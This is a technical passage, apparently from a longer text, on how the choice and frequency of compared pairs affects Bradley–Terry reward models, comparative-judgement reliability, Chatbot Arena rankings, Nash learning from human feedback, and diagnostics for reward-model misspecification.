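|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.15 | 1.17 |
| D-optimal | 38%, 32%, 30% | −0.06 | 1.11 |
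| Nearest to even, after an equal start | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.405 | 0.91 |
| Leader against random rival | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.405 | 0 |

An order with A first may well be better, since A wins a majority against both rivals, but nobody chose it for that reason. The developers chose a rule for picking comparisons to save labels, and that rule also determined which rivals counted in the ranking.

### Inflated reliability in educational assessment

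Examiners have met a related problem in comparative judgement, where judges repeatedly choose the better of two essays and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their choices into a scale of quality. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, call adaptive pairing a popular way to select the essays. The software tends to pair essays of similar estimated quality, much like a rule that picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Advocates reported reliabilities typically above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. In one trial, 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays with a reported reliability of 0.97.

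The usual measure estimates what share of the variation in fitted scores is real:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance of fitted scores}-\text{mean squared standard error}}{\text{variance of fitted scores}}.$$

In 2015, Bramley simulated the adaptive method and concluded that adaptivity itself had inflated the published figures. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts the dispute that followed and the change the software team made in response.

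A simple calculation shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose a large number of essays are all equally good, so every judgement is a coin toss and the true reliability is zero. Judges compare each essay $m$ times with random others. Luck alone gives the fitted scores a variance of about $4/m$. This equals the squared standard error, so the formula correctly gives a reliability of zero. The software then splits the essays into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half, and judges compare each essay another $m$ times, but only with others in its own half.

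These new comparisons do not measure the gap between the halves, so the gap that luck created remains unchanged. If the pairing had stayed random, the new results would have halved it. The variance of the final scores is 98% of its earlier value, while the extra judgements have cut the squared standard error to 50% of its earlier value. The formula therefore gives a reliability of $(0.98-0.50)/0.98=0.49$ for essays that do not differ at all.

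This inflation occurs even though the Bradley–Terry model holds and all true scores are equal. The formula gives 0.49 for any $m$, because more judgements shrink the spurious variance and the squared standard errors in the same proportion. If the essays differ in quality, the inflation fades as comparisons accumulate, because the real differences eventually account for most of the variance of the scores. A developer who uses apparent reliability to decide when to stop collecting labels would stop too early.

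According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, Bramley and Vitello also compared the two kinds of pairing on 150 scripts from a national school examination, with one set of examiners judging adaptive pairs and another judging random pairs. Examiners also compared every possible pair within a subset of essays, so that the stretching could be measured against a scale unaffected by adaptive selection.

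*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) finds that adaptive schedules can greatly increase the bias in fitted scores, that this bias may change the order of the items, and that current penalties on the scores don't correct for it. Concerns about this bias led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

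### Safeguards during collection

The most useful precaution is to reserve a fixed share of comparisons for random pairs. Suppose that in the running population, 20% of comparisons are random and the rest follow the nearest-to-even rule. Developers who start with C as a baseline no longer get stuck, because as random comparisons of A with B accumulate, the predicted win rate of B over A falls until A–B is nearer to even than A–C, and the rule switches to A–B.

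However, including some random pairs is not enough to restore the order that equal sampling would give. With 20% random pairs, A–B is still 13 times as frequent as each other pair, and A leads by 0.35. B would come first only if the random share exceeded 86%. Developers who want the reward to reflect random pairs must therefore fit the random comparisons separately or reweight the whole dataset. Fitting only a 20% random share makes standard errors about 2.2 times as large as if every comparison had been random, and it loses whatever the active rule gained.

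Reweighting requires a record of the probability that the system would select each pair, including the pairs it didn't select. Developers have to log these probabilities at the time, because reconstructing them later would take the exact model, candidate pool and random seed of every round. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives every other pair a probability of 0, and reweighting can't make up for comparisons that had no chance of being collected. Choosing some pairs at random solves this. With ten responses and 20% of selections made at random, each of the 45 possible pairs has at least a 0.44% chance of selection in every round. The reweighted results would be noisier, however, because a label collected with that probability would count 225 times as much as one that was certain to be collected.

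Zhao and Jun add a step to get valid confidence bounds. After the adaptive rounds end, their algorithm collects new labels for every pair those rounds selected and fits the final reward to the new labels alone. This roughly doubles the number of labels needed. Because the new labels played no part in choosing the pairs, lucky answers in the earlier rounds no longer make the reward look more reliable than it is. The old labels still determine how often each pair appears, though, and if people disagree in ways the model cannot express, the reward that the fit approaches depends on those frequencies.

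Whatever rule they use to choose training comparisons, developers should draw a test set at random before selection begins and keep it out of both selection and training. The comparisons a rule selects can't show how accurate the reward is on pairs the rule neglected. Under the leader rule, the final reward predicts that A wins 60% of the time against B and 60% against C, and the newly collected answers match. In a random test set of 300 comparisons, about 100 would be between B and C. The reward predicts an even split on these, but people would choose B in about 90. Those 300 labels can't also train the reward, but they are a small loss because a typical preference dataset has tens of thousands.

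## Making the result depend less on the comparisons collected

Developers often end up with comparisons in proportions they would not have chosen, because a language model or a selection rule determined the pairs. One remedy keeps the Bradley–Terry fit but reweights the comparisons to match proportions the developers choose. Another drops the single score per response, models people's choices on each pair directly, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats.

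### Weighting towards a target distribution

A target distribution states the share $\tau_{ij}$ that each pair would have in the dataset the developers want. If the pair's actual share is $q_{ij}$, each of its comparisons gets the weight $\tau_{ij}/q_{ij}$. This is called inverse-probability weighting, and the fit now maximizes

$$\ell_\tau(r)=\sum_{i<j}\frac{\tau_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\Big[w_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)+(n_{ij}-w_{ij})\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\Big].$$

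Since $n_{ij}$ is $q_{ij}$ times the total number of comparisons, $q_{ij}$ cancels and each pair counts in proportion to $\tau_{ij}$. The limiting reward is therefore the same as if the data had been collected at the target shares.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 comparisons from the population in the running example, 600 of A with B and 200 of each other pair. Without weights, A's learned reward is 0.18 above B's. To give the three pairs equal shares, developers would weight each A–B comparison by $0.333/0.6=0.56$ and each of the others by $0.333/0.2=1.67$. B's learned reward is then 0.15 above A's, as it is when people compare all three pairs equally often. With $\beta=0.1$, training on the unweighted reward would multiply the odds of A against B by about 6, and training on the weighted reward would divide them by about 4.

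Developers can reweight the same 1,000 comparisons to match other targets. If C is a realistic alternative only 10% of the time, and A and B share the rest equally, two independent draws produce A–B 4.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs. Weighting to those shares puts A ahead by 0.25. Weighting requires developers to state a target, but it doesn't show which target is right.

### What weighting costs and what it can't recover

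Weighting makes the estimate noisier when it gives large weights to pairs with few comparisons. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 comparisons with equal target shares.

| Reward difference | Collected equally | Collected 600, 200, 200 and weighted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| A and C | 0.102 | 0.126 |
| B and C | 0.087 | 0.104 |

The error in the difference between A and B is slightly smaller in the uneven dataset, because direct comparisons of A and B matter most for that difference and the uneven dataset has more of them. The other two errors grow by about a fifth.

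Greater imbalance reduces precision much more. If A–B makes up 98% of 10,000 comparisons and the other pairs 1% each, an A–C comparison counts 98 times as much as an A–B comparison. The weighted difference between A and B is then only as precise as about 1,170 equally spread comparisons would make it. Capping the largest weights changes the target. With a cap of 10 in this example, A–B keeps 3.3 times the influence of each other pair, and A leads B by 0.20 instead of trailing by 0.15.

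Reweighting cannot make up for a pair that nobody compared, because its collected share is zero. Suppose the developers have comparisons only for A–B and B–C, where A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. If everyone has a consistent ranking, the share of people who prefer A to C could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. With equal target shares, A ranks above B if that share is more than 70%, and B ranks above A if it is less. Collecting more labels on the same two pairs therefore wouldn't determine which ranks higher.

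Free-text responses are also difficult to weight because most pairs appear only once. Their shares of the dataset don't show how likely the system was to produce them, so developers have to use the probabilities from the sampling process. These probabilities can differ greatly between models. If the target policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the response's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Grouping responses that give the same answer and weighting the groups is more stable, but it assumes that people treat the members of a group alike.

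### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena applies the same estimator to whole language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models that the platform chooses, and votes. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns the votes into a ranking.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform's operators planned to handle some pairs being compared more often than others. They define a model's score as its value in the Bradley–Terry fit to a uniform distribution over pairs, and weight each vote by $1/P$, where $P$ is the probability that the platform selects that pair. Neither this definition nor their confidence intervals require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. The intervals use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the model is misspecified.

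The weights let the platform concentrate votes on the pairs where they are most useful. The paper's active rule selects each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for its win rate. If two pairs have the same estimated variance but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the rule selects the first about 31 times as often.

Chiang and colleagues also estimate each win rate separately, using a method that works even when earlier votes influence which pairs are selected. In each round, a pair scores $1/P_t$ if the platform shows it and the vote goes to its second model, and zero otherwise, where $P_t$ is the pair's probability of selection in that round. If that probability is 2%, a vote for the second model counts as 50. The expected score in each round is $P_t$ times the win rate times $1/P_t$, which equals the win rate, so the average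 over rounds is unbiased. The method requires every pair to keep some chance of selection.

A year later, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) saw no evidence that the platform was using the active rule from its own paper. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. (They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.) In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while one from the startup Reka took part in up to 3.3%.

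If the platform drew both models in proportion to rates like these, two of the most frequent models would meet about 100 times as often as two of the rarest. With correct weights and stable win rates, the rare models' scores would be noisier but would still estimate the same quantity. Without weights, the quantity being estimated would also change.

Removed models are harder to deal with. Singh and colleagues found that the platform had reduced the sampling of 205 models to nearly zero without announcing it, though its code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts was also changing. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed early was therefore compared only on the older mix.

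One simulation of the effect used four models and two kinds of task, where model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early comparisons came mostly from the first task and later ones mostly from the second. Removing D halfway through gave a completely different ranking of the four models. Weighting the pairs can't fix this, because the comparisons between D and the others on later prompts were never collected. On an equal mix of the two tasks, B would beat D 55% of the time, but comparisons from the first task alone give 90%.

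A second simulation ran 2,000 battles among seven models. Restricting which models could meet put four of them in the wrong order. The simulated votes followed a Bradley–Terry formula, so these errors came from too few connections between the models rather than from disagreement among voters.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users, and promised to mark retired models clearly. It disputed other findings, especially those about companies that test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a score, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Weighting pairs would not correct this gain, because it comes from choosing which scores to publish.

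Practice has since moved closer to the 2024 proposal. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still made models with high or uncertain scores more likely to be selected. The platform is now called Arena, and its current policy (Arena, 2026) describes sampling as typically uniform, with adjustments. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard code has gained a reweighting feature for models with fewer battles, which suggests that the earlier code lacked one. The operators have also kept a public list of retired models since June 2025 (LMArena, *Chatbot Arena Policy*).

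Gölz and colleagues point out that with a uniform target, the leaderboard's fit is effectively a Borda count, so every listed model counts equally as a rival, including models that hardly anyone uses. A company that lists five similar versions of a model gives that style of answer five times the influence on other models' scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others, so that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the learned reward.

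### Why weighting does not restore Arrow's condition

Weighting determines how much each rival counts, but people's opinions of those rivals still affect the order of A and B. In the earlier reversal, A overtakes B once 30% of people move C below A. All three pairs are equally frequent throughout, so weighting them to equal shares would change nothing.

A target with all its weight on A–B would prevent the reversal, but the fit would then provide no information about C. With any target that covers all three pairs, opinions of C can influence the scores of A and B when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified. Similarly, if a leaderboard targets equal shares for all pairs of listed models, adding a model changes the target for every score, and two models already listed may swap places.

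### Modelling the pair instead of the response

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. If the model can fit each pair separately, its best prediction for a pair is that pair's win rate. Fitting one pair better then doesn't require fitting another worse, so the number of comparisons per pair affects only how noisy the predictions are.

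These predictions do not form a ranking, so the developers need another way to choose a policy. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from policy $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. Nash learning from human feedback looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

One approach uses a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each wants people to prefer their own. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Since either player could copy the other and win half the time, the solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

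In the running population, the solution is always to produce A. That policy wins 60% of the time against B, 60% against C and 50% against itself. A policy that produces A with probability $a$ wins $0.5a+0.4(1-a)$ of its comparisons with A, which is less than half unless $a=1$. The solution is therefore the same however often each pair is compared, as long as all three pairs are covered. It also stays the same if C is removed or if the 30% move C below A, because a majority still prefers A to each remaining alternative.

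A KL penalty softens this result. Munos and colleagues subtract $\beta$ times each player's KL divergence from the reference model, and the equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

The exponent contains the response's win rate against the policy in place of the learned reward used in ordinary RLHF. That win rate is the response's Borda score when the responses it is compared with are drawn from the policy, so B gets a bigger boost than A when C makes up more than a quarter of the final policy's output. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often, this happens when $\beta$ is above 0.62. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy then produces A 63% of the time, B 30% and C 7%. If the reference model instead produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, B gets the bigger boost when $\beta$ is above 0.17. Which response gains most can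 therefore still depend on the reference model, but not on which pairs were collected.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues repeatedly improve the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model. They prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium in the idealized case where it stores a separate probability for each response. The current policy helps supply the rivals at every step, so developers don't have to fix a distribution of rivals in advance.

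Munos and colleagues also tried the method on summarization, with a large language model as the judge. One version beat their RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. But the two methods used different learned models, and the researchers do not present this as proof that their method is better. The experiment also did not vary which pairs the models trained on.

### How far the collected pairs stop mattering

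Munos and colleagues describe a preference model as "essentially invariant" to the distribution of its training data. The invariance is exact if there is unlimited data on every pair and the model is flexible enough to fit all the win rates. They say that approximate models and finite data bring some dependence back, and small examples show that this dependence can be large enough to change the chosen response.

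Limited data matter most when a majority is narrow. If 60% of people prefer A to B but only ten of the comparisons are between them, there is a 17% chance that B wins at least six. When that happens and the other two win rates are accurate, the unpenalized solution produces only B. How developers divide their labels among the pairs therefore affects how often they get the wrong answer.

Limited network capacity can change the answer even with unlimited data. Suppose the network predicts A–C correctly but can't distinguish A from C when either is compared with B. It then predicts the same win rate for B in both comparisons. This prediction is the average of B's 40% win rate over A and its 90% win rate over C, weighted by how often each pair appears. If the pairs are equally frequent, the prediction is 65%, so B seems to beat both A and C, and the method selects B. The prediction falls below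 50%, and the method selects A, only when A–B is more than four times as frequent as B–C.

The network has to extrapolate for pairs that nobody compared. If developers know only that 60% of people prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to B could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Either A or B could then be the right choice, and the network's design and its training on other prompts will determine which one it picks. Munos and colleagues claim that a practical advantage of preference models is that developers can keep one from one round of training to the next and add new comparisons. The need to extrapolate weakens this advantage because, although the old win rates remain valid, the updated policy produces new responses, and the model has not been trained on any comparisons that involve them.

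When majority preferences form a cycle, the solution is a mixture of responses. With three responses, the probability of each is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%. Suppose 55% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X. These majorities exceed 50% by 5, 10 and 20 points, so the policy produces X 29% of the time, Y 57% and Z 14%. If Z's majority over X shrinks to 55%, the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. X is now more likely than Y, although the preference between them has not changed. If the developers drop Z from the candidates, the policy produces only X. The method therefore does not satisfy Arrow's condition either.

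Munos and colleagues see such mixtures as an advantage when people disagree. In their example, each of three types of people has a firm preference within only one pair of responses, and these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy produces the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, while a policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward always produces the first. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximizing policy switches entirely to the second response, whereas the Nash policy hardly changes. This stability depends on the cycle, because with only two responses the unpenalized Nash policy also switches completely when a 51% majority becomes 49%.

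### The guarantee on average utility

Gölz and colleagues give the strongest argument for the method when the developers can't control which pairs people compare. As before, $b$ measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. With unlimited data, the best average utility achievable within the KL limit is at most

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

times what Nash learning achieves. At $b=5$ this factor is 2.53, so the policy secures at least 39% of the achievable average. The bound holds for any population, reference model, KL limit and distribution over pairs, as long as the data reveal all the win rates. For RLHF, by contrast, the loss has no upper limit when the choice of one response can depend on the other. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller factor if each person supplies only one comparison.

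The proof replaces the logistic curve that governs people's choices with straight lines. For utilities $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma\big(b(s-t)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\frac b4\,s-\frac12\cdot\frac{1-e^{-b}}{1+e^{-b}}\,t.$$

Let $s$ be a person's utility for a response from the Nash policy and $t$ their utility for a response from the best policy within the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so the left side averages at least zero over people and responses. The right side must then average at least zero, and rearranging that inequality gives the factor above. The argument doesn't depend on the collected frequencies, because the method uses only the win rates.

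The guarantee weakens as $b$ grows. People in the running example always choose the response they rank higher, which corresponds to an unlimited $b$, so the bound gives no guarantee for them. Suppose the 60% who rank A first value it at 0.01 and the other responses at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. Average utility is then 0.006 if the policy produces A and 0.4 if it produces B. If the 60% choose A every time, the win rate of A over B is still 60%, and Nash learning still selects A.

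## Testing and reporting a learned reward so that others can reproduce it

Five checks can help developers who keep a Bradley–Terry reward find out how much it depends on the pairs they compared. The first four need no new labels if several people have already answered each pair. In the running example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C, but a reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair is 0.15 higher for B than for A.

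### Compare predicted and observed win rates

The simplest check puts each pair's fitted win rate next to the observed one. With equal counts, the fit is wrong by 13.6 points on every pair in the running population. To judge whether such gaps are larger than noise would produce, developers can compute the likelihood-ratio statistic. With $\hat p_{ij}$ for the observed win rates and $\hat r$ for the fitted scores, it is

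$$2\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\big).$$

If the Bradley–Terry model is true and each pair has enough comparisons, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of independent score differences. Here that is $3-2=1$, so the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance about 5% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair and answers that match the population exactly, the statistic is 28.6. About 30 comparisons of each pair would be enough to detect the misfit 80% of the time.

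More labels reduce noise, but they don't remove the error that comes from fitting a model that can't match the win rates. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, simulated one set of win rates that follows the Bradley–Terry model and another that no scores can reproduce. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error of the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the second.

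The check detects nothing if the comparison graph has no loops, because the fit then matches every win rate. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove this for a similar statistic, designed for comparisons with numerical results such as winning margins. They also prove that the test has no power if nobody compared the responses whose results would be inconsistent. Very uneven numbers of comparisons per pair also weaken the test. In one simulation with 30 items, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had two or three on average. A test on all the pairs found an inconsistent set of three items 11% of the time, while a test on only the pairs with at least ten comparisons found it 68% of the time.

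Typical reward-model data have no loops to test, so developers can collect a small audit set instead. For example, 50 prompts with three responses each and 30 labels per pair would take 4,500 labels.

A common shortcut for sparse data is to group pairs by predicted win rate and compare each group's average prediction with its average observed win rate, but errors can cancel within a group. In the running population, the fit predicts 73.6% for A over C and 76.4% for B over C. Both pairs fall in the 70% to 80% group, where predicted and observed win rates both average 75%, although one prediction is 13.6 points too high and the other 13.6 points too low.

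### Add up the log-odds around a cycle

Since the model requires log-odds to add along a path, they must cancel on a round trip from A to B, on to C and back to A. In the running population they do not:

$$\underbrace{0.405}_{A\text{ over }B}+\underbrace{2.197}_{B\text{ over }C}-\underbrace{0.405}_{A\text{ over }C}=2.197.$$

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced HodgeRank, which extends this sum to the whole dataset. HodgeRank uses weighted least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the log-odds, then examines the residuals. With equal weights, the three pairs have equal residuals going around the triangle.

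| Pair | Log-odds | Part that scores explain | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| B over C | 2.197 | 1.465 | 0.732 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −1.138 | 0.732 |
| Sum | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

The cyclic part makes up 31% of the sum of squared log-odds. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small cyclic part means that scores describe the data well. The scores here put B above A by 0.33. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a smaller lead of 0.15 because it gives less weight to log-odds from lopsided pairs such as B–C.

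With more responses, the remainder consists of a curl, which comes from triangles whose log-odds don't cancel, and a harmonic component, which comes from longer loops. Jiang and colleagues draw a graph in which the log-odds cancel around every triangle but not around a loop of six responses, so a developer who sums log-odds only around triangles would miss the inconsistency. If people have compared every pair, the harmonic component is zero and checking triangles is enough.

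The sum around a cycle doesn't depend on how often people compared each pair, but the gaps between predicted and observed win rates do. If people compare A–B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit's error on A–B shrinks from 13.6 points to 1.8 and its errors on the other two grow to 18, while the sum stays at 2.197. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes a related objection to measuring inconsistency by the distance from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, because the fitted model is itself a distorted baseline.

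The standard error of the sum is the square root of the total of $1/(n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}))$ over the pairs in the loop. With 100 comparisons of each pair, it is 0.44, so the sum is five standard errors from zero.

Counting majority cycles is a much weaker test. The population in the running example, for instance, has none. In simulations with 30 items and ten comparisons of each pair, a classical test by Kendall and Smith that counts such cycles detected the inconsistency 8% of the time, while Singh and Davidov's test detected it 82% of the time. Singh and Davidov also applied their test to nine seasons of professional basketball and rejected the assumption of consistent scores in every season.

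### Refit without a candidate, and with other weights

Developers can remove one response at a time, along with all its comparisons, and refit the rest to see whether their order changes. A large sum around a cycle doesn't show this. Without C, A goes from 0.15 behind B to 0.405 ahead. Without A, B's lead over C grows from 1.17 to 2.197. With only three responses, this check and the previous two test the same condition, so they pass or fail together. In a larger set, refitting shows which responses affect the order at the top.

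Refitting the reward without one of the responses uses less data, so some change is expected. Resampling the answers and repeating the fits with and without that response shows how large a change noise alone would cause. The check can't show the effect of responses that the developers never sampled. It is also uninformative if they compared every response with a single baseline, because removing any other response doesn't change the remaining rewards, and removing the baseline leaves no comparisons to fit.

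The fourth check is to fit the reward to the same comparisons twice, once with pairs weighted by how often they were collected and once with inverse-probability weights that match a target distribution. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the two rewards differ only by noise. Developers can also compute the range of results over all possible weights. In the running population, A's reward minus B's can be anywhere from −1.79, when A–B has almost no weight, to 0.405, when one of the other pairs has almost none. Because this range includes both signs, whether A or B ranks higher depends on the weights.

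If developers compared only A with C and B with C, this check would find no difference, because every weighting gives the same reward. That reward puts B 1.79 above A, which is the most extreme value in the range.

### Test on pairs from another source

Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data omit the same pairs. If developers compared only A–C and B–C, new labels on those two pairs would match the fitted win rates, but the reward would correctly predict only 40% of new labels on A–B, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

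A poor result on new pairs has at least two possible causes. The network may never have seen similar responses, or there may be no single reward that fits both sources of pairs. Adding the new pairs to the training data helps to tell these causes apart. If the refitted reward predicts both sources well, the original data lacked coverage. If it improves on the new pairs only by getting worse on the old ones, the model is misspecified, either because people disagree or because the network is too limited.

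Pukdee and colleagues' results show how much accuracy can vary with the training set. They trained four linear rewards on the same frozen language model, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, then tested all four on UltraFeedback pairs that an existing reward model had labelled.

| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
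| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 74.0% |

The standard errors over five seeds were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, so seeds don't explain the 8-point range. Pukdee and colleagues attribute part of the range to how well each dataset's pairs cover the response differences that matter in the test set. The two lowest-scoring datasets emphasize safety and had the poorest coverage. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also trained and tested rewards on three datasets, and the reward trained on the same dataset as the test usually did best.

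### Separate the pairs from noise and seeds

Two learned rewards can differ because different people answered, because training started from a different random seed, or because the developers compared different pairs. Developers can tell these causes apart by varying one at a time.

Developers can use the bootstrap to estimate the noise that comes from having a limited number of answers. For each pair, they randomly draw as many answers as they collected, with replacement, and fit the reward again. They repeat this a few hundred times to see how much the result varies. The number of answers per pair has to stay fixed, because changing it would also change the design. If some people answered many questions, developers should resample people instead of single answers. Next, they retrain on the original data with new seeds. Finally, they collect a second dataset from the same population with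 the same candidates and the same number of labels, changing only how often each pair appears.

Suppose the developers do this with A, B and C, using 3,000 comparisons per design. The first design compares all three pairs equally often, and the second compares A with B three times as often as either of the other pairs.

| What changes | Effect on $r_A-r_B$ |
|---|---|
| The answers, within the equal design | standard deviation 0.05 |
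| The answers, within the second design | standard deviation 0.04 |
| The seed | none |
| The design | moves from −0.15 to 0.18 |

The seed has no effect because a fit with three free scores has only one solution. The shift between designs is almost five times its standard error of 0.07. About 1,400 comparisons per design would be enough to detect the shift 90% of the time. The developers need about 3,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing, at statistical significance, that the equal design puts B first.

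The seed can substantially affect a neural reward model. Developers might use 5,000 prompts with four responses each and collect 20,000 labels under each of two designs for choosing pairs. They could then make five resampled datasets per design and train five seeds on each, which gives 50 reward models. They should resample whole prompts because most pairs have at most one label. A simple way to compare two of the models is to measure the share of test pairs that they rank in opposite orders. This needs no human labels, and with one pair from each of 1,000 new prompts, the standard error is about one percentage point when the share is near 10%.

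The developers then compare the average disagreement between rewards trained with different seeds on the same dataset, on resampled datasets from one design, and on datasets from the two designs. Disagreement between resampled datasets includes the effect of seeds, and disagreement between designs includes the effects of both seeds and resampling, so the choice of pairs matters only to the extent that disagreement is larger between designs than between resampled datasets. Labels on the test pairs that the two designs' rewards rank differently would show which reward people agree with more often.

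*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues that repeating the seed is the control condition for such experiments, because it shows the differences that appear when nothing of interest has changed. In its language-model training runs, the variation between seeds was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ takes about

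$$2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds for each design. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning runs whose scores vary by 5 points between seeds. A 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, and a 2-point gain about 99. It warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, which measures something else.

### What researchers have measured

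Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a Bradley–Terry ranking. Trying every subset would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the score difference between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refit the model exactly. Any reversal they reported is therefore certain, but the method can miss others.

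| Data | Votes dropped to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the two decisive votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Close scores also make a ranking fragile, so the Chatbot Arena result may mainly reflect a near tie between the two GPT-4 versions.

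A ranking can pass a test that drops votes and still depend on how often each pair is compared. With 1,000 comparisons spread equally across the pairs in the running population, B has 433 wins and A has 400. The developers would have to drop 34 of B's wins over A, or 3.4% of the data, to put A first. The ranking therefore passes the 1% standard that Huang and colleagues use, but comparing A with B twice as often as any other pair would reverse it.

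Reward models trained with different random seeds can have similar accuracy but score responses very differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both the summarization and the helpfulness tasks. An experiment on the choice of pairs should therefore measure which responses score highest under each learned reward, as well as the reward's accuracy.

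In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical settings and data and got a wide range of scores for the same response. Part of that range is harmless, because only the gaps between the scores of different responses matter, but those gaps varied too. The underlying language model was frozen, so the differences came only from training the final part of the network.

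The base model also affects the learned reward. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that performance varies significantly when only the base model changes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained rewards based on Llama and Gemma on the same 80,000 preferences and found that they inherited different values from their base models. More preference data reduced the gap, while the source of the data made little difference. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, whichever of two preference datasets they learned from.

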